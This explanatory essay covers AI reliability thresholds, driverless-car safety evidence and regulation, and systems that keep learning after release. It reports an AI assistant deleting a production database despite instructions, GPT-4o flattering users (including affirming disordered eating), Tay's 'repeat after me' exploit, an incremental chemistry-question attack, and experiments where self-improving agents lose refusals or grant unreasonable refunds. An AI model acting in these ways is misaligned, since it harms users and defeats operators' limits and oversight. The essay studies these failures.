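| Cost of a check | £1 | £3 |
| Share of errors the check catches | 90% | 99% |
| Net value without a check | £4.00 | −£95 |
| Net value with a check | £3.90 | £1 |

The dosing system makes 50 times fewer errors than the drafting assistant, but nobody should use it unchecked. The drafting assistant is slightly more valuable without a check, because reading each letter costs £1 and prevents only 90p of harm on average. If the letters went to important clients and each error cost £200, an unchecked letter would lose £5 on average and a checked one would gain £3.

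Without a check, the drafting assistant breaks even if one letter in four is wrong, but the dosing system breaks even only if at most one dose in 20,000 is wrong. Even with a check, the dosing system depends on a very attentive pharmacist. If the pharmacist catches 95% of the errors instead of 99%, the hospital loses £3 per dose. A pharmacist who sees 999 correct doses for every wrong one may well start approving them out of habit.

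The benefit also has to be measured against what would happen without the system, including doctors' mistakes and the harm caused by delays. When benefits and harms are averaged, many small benefits can outweigh a death, even though the patient who dies receives none of them. A hospital could instead set a limit on fatal errors first, as the aircraft engineers do, and then use the calculation to choose among the systems that meet it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement.

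### What a clean record proves

Testers must estimate a system's error rate before they can apply any of these limits. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that the system passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so if the system passes all n tests, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

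If the tea robot pours 10,000 cups without a scald, its builder can be 95% confident only that it scalds someone at most about once in 3,300 pours. In a tearoom that serves 200 cups a day, that could still mean a scald every 17 days. To show with the same confidence that a dosing system errs at most once in 20,000 doses, testers need 60,000 correct doses in a row. If one is wrong, they need about 95,000 doses in total. To show that an aircraft failure happens at most once in a billion hours, they would need three billion hours without one, or about 340 years of non-stop flying by 1,000 aircraft.

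*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) examines how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a driverless car would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance.

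It takes much longer to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose they really cause 20% fewer deaths. Over 5.4 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the driverless cars about 43. The number of deaths varies so much by chance that a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. Kalra and Paddock conclude that demonstrating the cars' reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so test-driving alone can't provide the evidence before the cars go on sale.

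Testers can reduce the mileage they need by counting events more common than deaths, such as crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) pointed out that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, and that a hundred cars could drive that far in a year. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. But the comparison could mislead if driverless cars crashed less often but their crashes were deadlier.

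Testers also usually know something about a system before they test it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to the same list, a safety researcher objects that no company would build a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it drives anywhere. Suppose the car causes one death per billion miles or, if it has a hidden flaw, one per 10 million. If engineers start out thinking there is a 10% chance of the flaw, 30 million miles without a death reduce that chance to about 0.6%. If they start at 50%, the same miles reduce it to 5%. Test driving adds to the earlier evidence but can't replace it, so engineers combine test results with evidence about the design in a safety case.

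The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble the system's later use. Asking a chatbot one question a thousand times reveals little about how it will answer others. A clean record may no longer apply after the developer changes the system.

### Fewer mistakes, or safer ones

The expected harm from a checked system is e(1 − d)H. A developer can reduce it by making the system err less often, by catching more of its errors, or by limiting the damage from those that get through. Halving e, 1 − d or H reduces the expected harm by the same amount, but some of these reductions are much harder to achieve and to prove than others.

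When a pharmacist checks the dosing system's output, the hospital breaks even, after paying for the check, only if at most one dose in 50,000 is wrong when it reaches a patient. Showing this directly would take 150,000 doses without an error. The hospital could instead test the two parts separately. If the system gets 1,500 doses right in a row, its error rate is probably no higher than 1 in 500. If the pharmacist catches all 300 wrong doses that testers have planted, the pharmacist's miss rate is probably no higher than 1 in 100. Multiplying these limits gives 1 in 50,000 after only 1,800 tests.

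The shortcut works only if real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, and they weren't for Wu and colleagues' models. It also fails if the system and the pharmacist tend to make mistakes on the same patients, such as those with a rare kidney disease.

Limiting the damage can be easier still. An infusion pump that refuses any dose above a fixed maximum prevents large overdoses, whatever the software recommends, although it doesn't prevent doses that are too small. The tearoom owner could have the robot serve lukewarm tea. The robot would spill just as often without scalding anyone, but she might lose customers.

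Permissions and backups are often the most useful ways to limit the damage a software agent can do. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant made by Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The assistant couldn't have deleted anything if it had been given read-only access, and its users could have restored most of what they lost from a recent backup. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore lists recoverability among the properties to measure in any system that acts on the outside world.

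Some mistakes can't be caught in time or reversed. Once a nurse has injected a drug that has no antidote, a second opinion comes too late. The hospital has to apply its checks and limits before the injection, and if it can't make them good enough, it should leave the decision to a doctor rather than an AI system.

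## Should machines be held to a higher standard than people?

Hospitals can't eliminate mistakes by leaving decisions to doctors, because doctors make them too. If software errs less often than a doctor and the hospital still refuses to use it, the hospital is holding the machine to a higher standard than the person, and some patients will be worse off. Driverless cars are a good case for judging whether that higher standard can be right, because governments have counted human drivers' crashes for decades and one company's driverless cars have now covered enough miles for a comparison.

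### The price of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares letting the public use driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with making everyone wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

Their model estimates how much Americans will travel, what share of the miles driverless cars will cover, and how dangerous each kind of driving will be. Roughly, if D people would otherwise die on the roads in a year, driverless cars cover a share s of the miles, and those cars are safer than people by a fraction g, then

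lives saved that year = D × s × g

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
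| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The cars as first sold would save very few of those lives. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If that many would still die each year without self-driving cars, then self-driving cars that cover 10% of the miles and are 10% safer would save 370 lives a year, while ones that cover 80% and are 90% safer would save about 26,600. Early release saves more lives because people start replacing their old cars sooner and because the new ones improve.

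Waiting to release autonomous vehicles did not save more lives in the long run than releasing them early in any scenario, though in some the two policies saved about the same number. Over shorter periods, early release saved more lives in nearly all scenarios, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

Kalra and Groves expect driverless cars to improve faster when more people use them, because the software learns from the miles it drives. Their model doesn't test this because, as Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the cars' safety over time is one of its inputs. Whoever runs the model has to supply the pace of improvement.

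If the assumption is wrong, the early cars might stay 10% safer until 2040, when developers reach 90% through testing alone. Early release is still better if the cars already on the road can download the new software, because millions of them would reach 90% at once. If they can't, their owners may keep driving the inferior version for years. And if early release somehow left the cars at 10% permanently, they would save only about 3,000 lives a year even if they drove 80% of all miles, and waiting would be the better policy.

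The model also leaves out some dangers. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* points out that it ignores the possibility of terrorists hacking the cars. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right moment for release probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND discloses that her husband ran a robotics company that was developing driverless vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the report.)

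### The crash records so far

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo staff, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer such crashes.

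*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, found a smaller but still large advantage for the cars. The researchers reviewed reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars. Companies have had to report even tiny bumps, which human drivers seldom do, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police in each case. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That rate is 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and its results depend on the researchers' reading of short and often censored descriptions.

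The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and some of their cars are old. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls it unfair to compare this group with a new robotaxi that is full of safety equipment and drives slowly on good roads in benign conditions. Both studies leave out motorways, but in the independent study nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could have been hurt.

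The advantage also varies by city. It was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its cars crashed about as often as people did. Nobody can make the same calculation for its competitors, because, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, they don't publish their mileage. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is the research body that carried out the independent study.)

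It is harder to tell whether the cars became safer by driving more, as Kalra and Groves assumed. Earlier studies put the crash rate 64% and 55% below that of human drivers, so Teoh and colleagues conclude only that Waymo has maintained its level of safety as it expanded. The rate of crashes with any injury has apparently risen. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, reported 0.41 per million miles over the first 7.1 million miles, and the rate over all 271.3 million is 0.67. But the early rate is based on about three crashes, and Waymo has since entered new areas.

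Crashes in which an airbag went off are common enough to be more informative. A worked example on Waymo's website gives 34 such crashes in 71.1 million miles. The later totals imply about 46 more in the next 200 million, so the rate has fallen from about 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles. This drop is the best sign of improvement in the public figures, but they don't show how much of it came from what the software learned on the road and how much from better sensors, better simulation or a different mix of streets.

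Waymo's record is also a poor guide to the policy that Kalra and Groves modelled, because its cars were already far more than 10% safer than people in the earliest of these comparisons. Nobody has yet tested what happens when a company releases cars that are only slightly safer than people.

Developers may have little room for failure, as Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, found. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and drove away. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

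A human driver hit the pedestrian first, and the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian for seconds. Much of the damage to Cruise came from how it handled the accident. Regulators had no reliable crash rate to weigh the accident against, and they had reason to doubt what Cruise told them. Any lives that Cruise's cars might have saved later were also lost, which is the kind of loss Kalra had warned about.

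### What people forgive

Psychologists have tested whether people judge machines more harshly than they judge each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as estimating from business students' applications how well the students had done. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes. Some participants first saw how the model performed, and others didn't. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's forecasts or on a person's.

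Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the person. Seeing the person make mistakes discouraged them much less. They tended to believe that people learn from mistakes better than a model does.

Later experiments found limits to this. The same three researchers reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people who hadn't seen any errors often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Benedikt Berger and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on a familiar algorithm that erred than on a familiar person who did, but this changed when the algorithm visibly improved. Turing, too, had tolerated errors only from a pupil who improves.

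Overconfidence also biases people's judgments of driverless cars. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) surveyed more than 4,500 people and found that many would not switch to a driverless car unless it was extremely safe, perhaps unrealistically so, partly because most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes she crashes half as often as other drivers will see a car that is 10% safer than average as less safe than driving herself. If she is right, her refusal is sensible. But most people can't be much safer than the typical driver, so many of those who refuse must be overestimating how safely they drive.

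Hospital staff show the same tendency. Anders Lenskjold and colleagues (2023) describe a Copenhagen hospital that had just introduced a program to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. When the program misclassified its first patient, the team realised nobody had decided how many errors were acceptable. They surveyed the radiology department, whose staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from a person but only 6.8% from the program.

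Suppose the radiologists are wrong in 11% of cases and the program in 9%. By the department's standards the radiologists pass and the program fails, so 20 more patients in every thousand get the wrong grade than if the program did the grading. That is hard to defend if the harm to a patient is the same either way. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that a general mistrust of AI may explain the gap, and that people don't extend to a program the goodwill that helps colleagues forgive one another. They also mention fear of unknown errors, which is a better reason for a stricter standard, because a radiology department has a fair idea of how its own staff go wrong. The survey covered a single department and a low-risk task, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

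### The case for asking more of a machine

Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at once, while human drivers make theirs separately. Suppose human drivers in some region kill about 100 people a year, while a driverless fleet would have a 1% chance each year of killing 9,000 people because of a hidden flaw and would otherwise kill nobody. The fleet would average 90 deaths a year, fewer than the human drivers. Yet a regulator who watched it for ten years would have about a 90% chance of seeing no deaths and learning nothing about the flaw. The disaster could also overwhelm the hospitals, which 100 deaths spread over a year would not.

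Machines may also make errors that nobody thought to test for. A driving examiner can pass a learner after a short drive because people have a lot in common. Someone who brakes sensibly for a cyclist almost certainly knows not to drive off with a person under the car, so the examiner doesn't need to check. Cruise's car could stop for a collision and still make that mistake. A good average may also hide conditions in which autonomous vehicles do badly. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, which summarises a report in Autocar, mentions University of Central Florida research in which autonomous vehicles crashed five times as often as human drivers in low light, such as at dawn or dusk.

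Courts may also find it harder to hold someone responsible for harm caused by software. They can ban or imprison a reckless driver, and the victim's family can see it happen. But if software kills somebody, the cause may be a decision that hundreds of engineers made together years before, and the company may have better lawyers than the family.

People harmed by a machine may have had nothing to gain from it. Suppose driverless cars save 40 passengers a year but kill 10 more pedestrians than human drivers did. Total deaths fall by 30, but the pedestrians never agreed to the exchange, and many of them may be too poor to ride in such a car. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* therefore brings legal and ethical issues into a decision that engineers have mostly discussed as technical.

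### What stricter standards cost

These are serious reasons, but most of them don't support a demand for fewer errors than people make.

The danger of a shared flaw is a reason to introduce the software gradually, keep some cars on the older version and be able to stop the fleet quickly. A lower average error rate wouldn't help much, since the fleet in the example already had one. Sharing software also means that one fix can reach every car. Cruise responded to the dragging by changing the software in all 950 of its cars, whereas a driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving.

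A system that makes strange errors should be released only after more evidence has been gathered, from a wider range of conditions. Once there is enough evidence, a death caused by a strange error is no worse than one caused by a familiar error. Human drivers also make errors that software never does, such as falling asleep at the wheel or driving drunk, and other road users have merely got used to them.

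If nobody is answerable for a crash, the remedy is a law that makes somebody answerable, because making the cars twice as safe would still leave the remaining victims with nobody to hold responsible. Judging fairness between groups requires checking each group separately. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists, so both groups seem to have benefited in its cities. Teoh and colleagues recorded only three driverless Waymo crashes with cyclists, too few to confirm the benefit for cyclists.

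The strongest argument against holding self-driving cars to a higher standard is that people will keep driving in the meantime. Road crashes killed 39,345 people in the United States in 2024, about 108 a day. A regulator who rejects a car that is safer than human drivers chooses to allow some deaths the car would have prevented, even though nobody will be able to identify the victims. This argument is weaker when the alternative to the machine is better than an average person, such as a radiologist who checks the program's work.

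Some margin makes sense while the evidence is uncertain. A regulator could require that even the pessimistic end of the estimate be better than the human rate. The independent study's range of 60% to 75% fewer crashes would easily meet that requirement, at least for Waymo's present cities. A car whose estimate ranged from 30% fewer crashes to 10% more would have to wait for more data. This kind of margin shrinks as the evidence grows, unlike a fixed demand for near perfection.

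### Careful and competent

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer with them than without them. The Act requires an acceptably safe standard of driving and an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, so it doesn't require perfection.

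According to *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), a government research page, the law also judges human drivers by the "careful and competent" standard. The Act therefore formally holds machines to the same standard as people, but in practice it requires more of machines, because many drivers are tired, distracted or drunk and fall below that standard every day.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper the government published in June, sets out draft principles. The government had considered a higher standard than "careful and competent", which some respondents thought unambitious. One survey suggested that a stricter rule could considerably increase public support for the cars. The government decided against a higher standard because nobody could define or measure it, a forthcoming United Nations regulation uses the same wording as the Act, and delay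 would postpone the safety benefits. In workshops the government commissioned, members of the public moderately supported "careful and competent", and supported it more when they understood that it meant better than average.

The draft sets out ten principles for behaviour instead of a numerical target. They include anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the conditions the car was designed for. Showing that a car has a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers would take far more driving than British trials will provide for years, and the government has to decide before then. Under one principle, the vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which would rule out the trade-off of saving 40 passengers but killing 10 pedestrians. Under another, any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired,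 attentive and law-abiding, which most published crash comparisons do not do.

A list of behaviours is easier to examine than a death rate, but because it was drawn from what good human drivers do, it may miss errors that only a machine would make.

The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and much of the system is still unfinished. Later that month, Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported that insurers were waiting for a separate consultation on the wider rules and that the industry expected broader use of approved vehicles from 2027.

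Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run driverless pilot services. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under the older minicab licensing rules, which require a licensed driver in the seat. That driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey. Popa (2026) reported the next day in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process.

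The safety driver's presence may make it harder for an injured person to get compensation. Under a 2018 law, the insurer must pay when a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim doesn't have to prove negligence. But that rule covers only vehicles that nobody needs to monitor. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the London law firm Anthony Gold, concludes that a vehicle with a safety driver would appear to fall outside the rule, so someone hit by one of the new taxis might have to prove that a person was at fault.

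## What happens when a system keeps learning after release?

When a regulator compares a driverless car with a careful human driver, the result applies to the software in the car at the time. If the software kept learning from every journey, that result would gradually go out of date, as would a safety case or a clean test record. How much this matters today depends on what "learning" means, because people use the word for several things that a released system can do.

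### Four kinds of learning in use

Suppose a customer tells the tea robot that it has overfilled her cup. The robot could pour less until she leaves and then discard the correction. It could save a note about her cup and read it when she comes back. Its maker could collect complaints from every tearoom, train a new version in the workshop and install it next month. Or the robot could change the numbers in its own formula on the spot and pour slightly differently for everyone from then on.

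In a language model, those adjustable numbers are called weights.

| Kind of learning | What changes | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting within one conversation | The text the model is reading | Nearly every chatbot |
| Storing notes or memories | A file or database outside the model | Common in chatbots and agents |
| Retraining on feedback | The weights, from one version to the next | Common, usually at intervals of months |
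| Continuous learning | The weights, during use | Mostly research |

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, uses "continual learning" only for changes that happen automatically, which excludes new versions from the developer. It describes adaptation within a conversation and stored memories as already in wide use, and continuous changes to the weights as a subject of active research. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that leading developers keep training and use separate, so a model learns nothing while people are talking to it. A thumbs-up can influence the next version but doesn't change the current one. In November, Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* still described the knowledge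 in Google's models as frozen at a cutoff date.

Some companies retrain much faster. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It trains this model on which suggestions people accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company does the same for Composer, a model that writes and edits code, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Each version stays fixed while people use it. Inc. Russia reports that a start-up called Trajectory now sells automatic retraining to other firms, whose models learn from feedback on tasks such as analysing contracts.

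### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours, Tay was repeating racist and political abuse that users had sent it and then producing some of its own, eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated effort by some users.

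Tay, which people often cite as a machine that learned racism from the public, made some of its offensive posts because users dictated them. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) describes how users could write "repeat after me" and have Tay post whatever followed. A chatbot with that feature would have posted the dictated abuse even if it never learned anything. Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), doesn't explain how Tay stored or used what people wrote, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the offensive posts came from learning.

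Microsoft had tested Tay beforehand and already ran a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, for about 40 million people in China, but that experience did little to predict what would happen on American Twitter. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test on 30 March, and it posted about drugs before the company shut it down again.

When a system learns from the public, a small number of hostile users can have a large influence on it. Suppose it gives every message equal weight, and 1% of users are hostile but send 50 times as many messages as everyone else does per person. Those users then supply about a third of the messages it learns from. The builder can limit each person's influence and remove abusive messages before training. But Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that an attacker might send a long series of innocent-looking chemistry questions,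 each of which makes the system slightly more willing to help with the next. A filter that checks one message at a time would miss this attack.

### The update that flattered

Ordinary users can also teach a system bad habits. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. AI researchers call this sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account of the cause.

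OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

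A small shift in the weight of a signal can have this effect. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. On the main signal, an honest answer scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. On user ratings, the honest answer scores 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, honesty wins by 0.68 to 0.62. If they make up 40%, flattery wins by 0.66 to 0.64, and training starts to reinforce it. (The figures are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights for the signals.)

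OpenAI had several chances to notice the update's sycophancy before release. The update did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who got the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had been trained to raise. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to these impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

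The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and got them. OpenAI could restore the old model, but that wouldn't undo what people had already done on ChatGPT's advice.

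OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when it can't measure them precisely. It had retrained the model between versions and paused to test it before release, but the fault still reached users. A system that changed its weights during use would not have had that pause for testing.

### Forgetting, and learning from oneself

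Learning something new can damage what a system learned earlier, even if the new lesson is correct. Suppose the tea robot tilts the pot by w times the size of the vessel, and w = 2 is right for teacups. The robot then spends a week serving mugs, for which w = 3 is right, and learning moves w to 3. When the robot goes back to serving teacups, it tilts the pot too far and they all overflow.

Many skills share a language model's billions of weights, so learning a new skill can damage old ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that it still affects modern language models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the same weights hold a model's safety training, including its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

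A model can also lose that habit by learning from user satisfaction. Suppose 98 of every 100 users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. Giving in usually pleases people, so the model will learn to do it, even for the two without a legitimate reason.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three ways researchers try to prevent forgetting: mixing old examples into new training, slowing changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, and adding new weights for new skills. Google's "sleep" framework, which the company described on 27 October 2026, adds new weights. While in use, the model stores new information in short-term components. During scheduled offline periods, it moves that information into the new weights, then trains on examples it generated. Search Engine Journal reports that in a test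 on a series of unfamiliar languages, the model retained almost everything it had learned of the earlier ones. Google has not announced that any product uses the framework.

Practice on self-made examples helps only if something filters out the bad ones, as Google's method does. Without a filter, a system can treat the effects of its own actions as evidence. Suppose half of the tearoom's guests prefer black tea and half green, but by chance the robot's records show 52% for black, so it suggests black to everyone. If 40% of guests accept any suggestion and the rest order what they like, 70% will order black. The robot records this as a strong preference for black tea, although the guests' tastes haven't changed. If the owner then stops buying green, the figure will rise to 100%.

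### Agents that improved and became less safe

An agent can also lose its safeguards without a hostile user or a misguided rating scheme. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that improve themselves from experience by retraining their own models, storing memories, building tools, or rearranging the steps they follow. It calls harmful changes of this kind "misevolution."

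In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these notes. With the notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with notes, it neither refused nor produced a working attack. Only the notes had changed, not the model's weights. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop in refusals came from the strategies themselves and how much from giving the model more text about how to complete coding tasks.

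Another experiment tested whether agents would repeat actions that had worked before, even against a user's interests. The researchers wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and their ratings. In one, reassurance and advice to breathe deeply had worked well, and the agent gave the same advice to somebody who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model did so. The researchers had designed the histories to mislead, so the result shows that models can be misled this way but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

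In another experiment, a customer service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and was tested every ten. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60, it had become much less safe.

Safety declined more gradually in models that retrained themselves. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues tested such models every ten steps during 200 steps of training and found a steady decline in safety, even though the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

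The other two kinds of self-improvement had similar results. When agents built a tool for one task and reused it on a riskier one, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best model rejected only 7% of them. And when a program rearranged an agent's workflow to improve its coding, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow produced three answers and tended to pick the most detailed, which for a harmful request could be a working attack instead of a harmless imitation.

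Simple remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%. A warning to check outside software for dangers worked better, raising the same model's refusals from 7% to 69%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

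More direct forms of self-improvement are at an early stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes research posted on 16 November in which a model edited some of its own 27 billion weights. In the main experiment, the model made an edit in three of eight reported sessions and withdrew its attempt in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so gains didn't accumulate across sessions. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The researchers recommend that a person approve every model produced this way. No independent group is known to have repeated the work, and the mathematics scores don't show whether an edited model would still refuse harmful requests.

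### Approving a product that will change

In his 1947 lecture, Turing imagined a machine that modified its own instructions until nobody would recognise them, but still did worthwhile calculations. He thought people would have to admit that they had not foreseen its progress when they wrote the first instructions. Regulators who approve products that change after release require manufacturers to foresee those changes, at least in outline.

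In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, and a manufacturer that changes one significantly normally has to apply again. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Consider software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable, which is similar to an example in the FDA's own guidance. With invented numbers, the process would go like this:

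1. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. It wants to retrain the software on more patients to reduce false alarms, without missing more emergencies.
2. It writes a protocol for making and testing those changes. This states where the new data will come from, how the manufacturer will keep test patients out of the training data, and what a new version must achieve. If the approved version catches 90% of emergencies, a new one must catch at least 90%, overall and in each age group, with fewer false alarms.
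3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the tests address the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan and the device, and authorises both.
5. The manufacturer retrains the software and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer installs it and tells the hospitals what has changed, without a new application. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

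Suppose the manufacturer later finds that the software can predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead. Doctors would use such a warning differently from an alarm, and the plan doesn't cover it, so the manufacturer would have to apply to the FDA again before offering it.

A plan can also allow software to update itself, if the manufacturer can specify the limits and tests in advance. This suits a device with one job, because its maker can say what a better version would do. Specifying the limits and tests would be much harder for a general chatbot. OpenAI's update passed the tests the company had chosen, but none of them measured the quality that caused the trouble.

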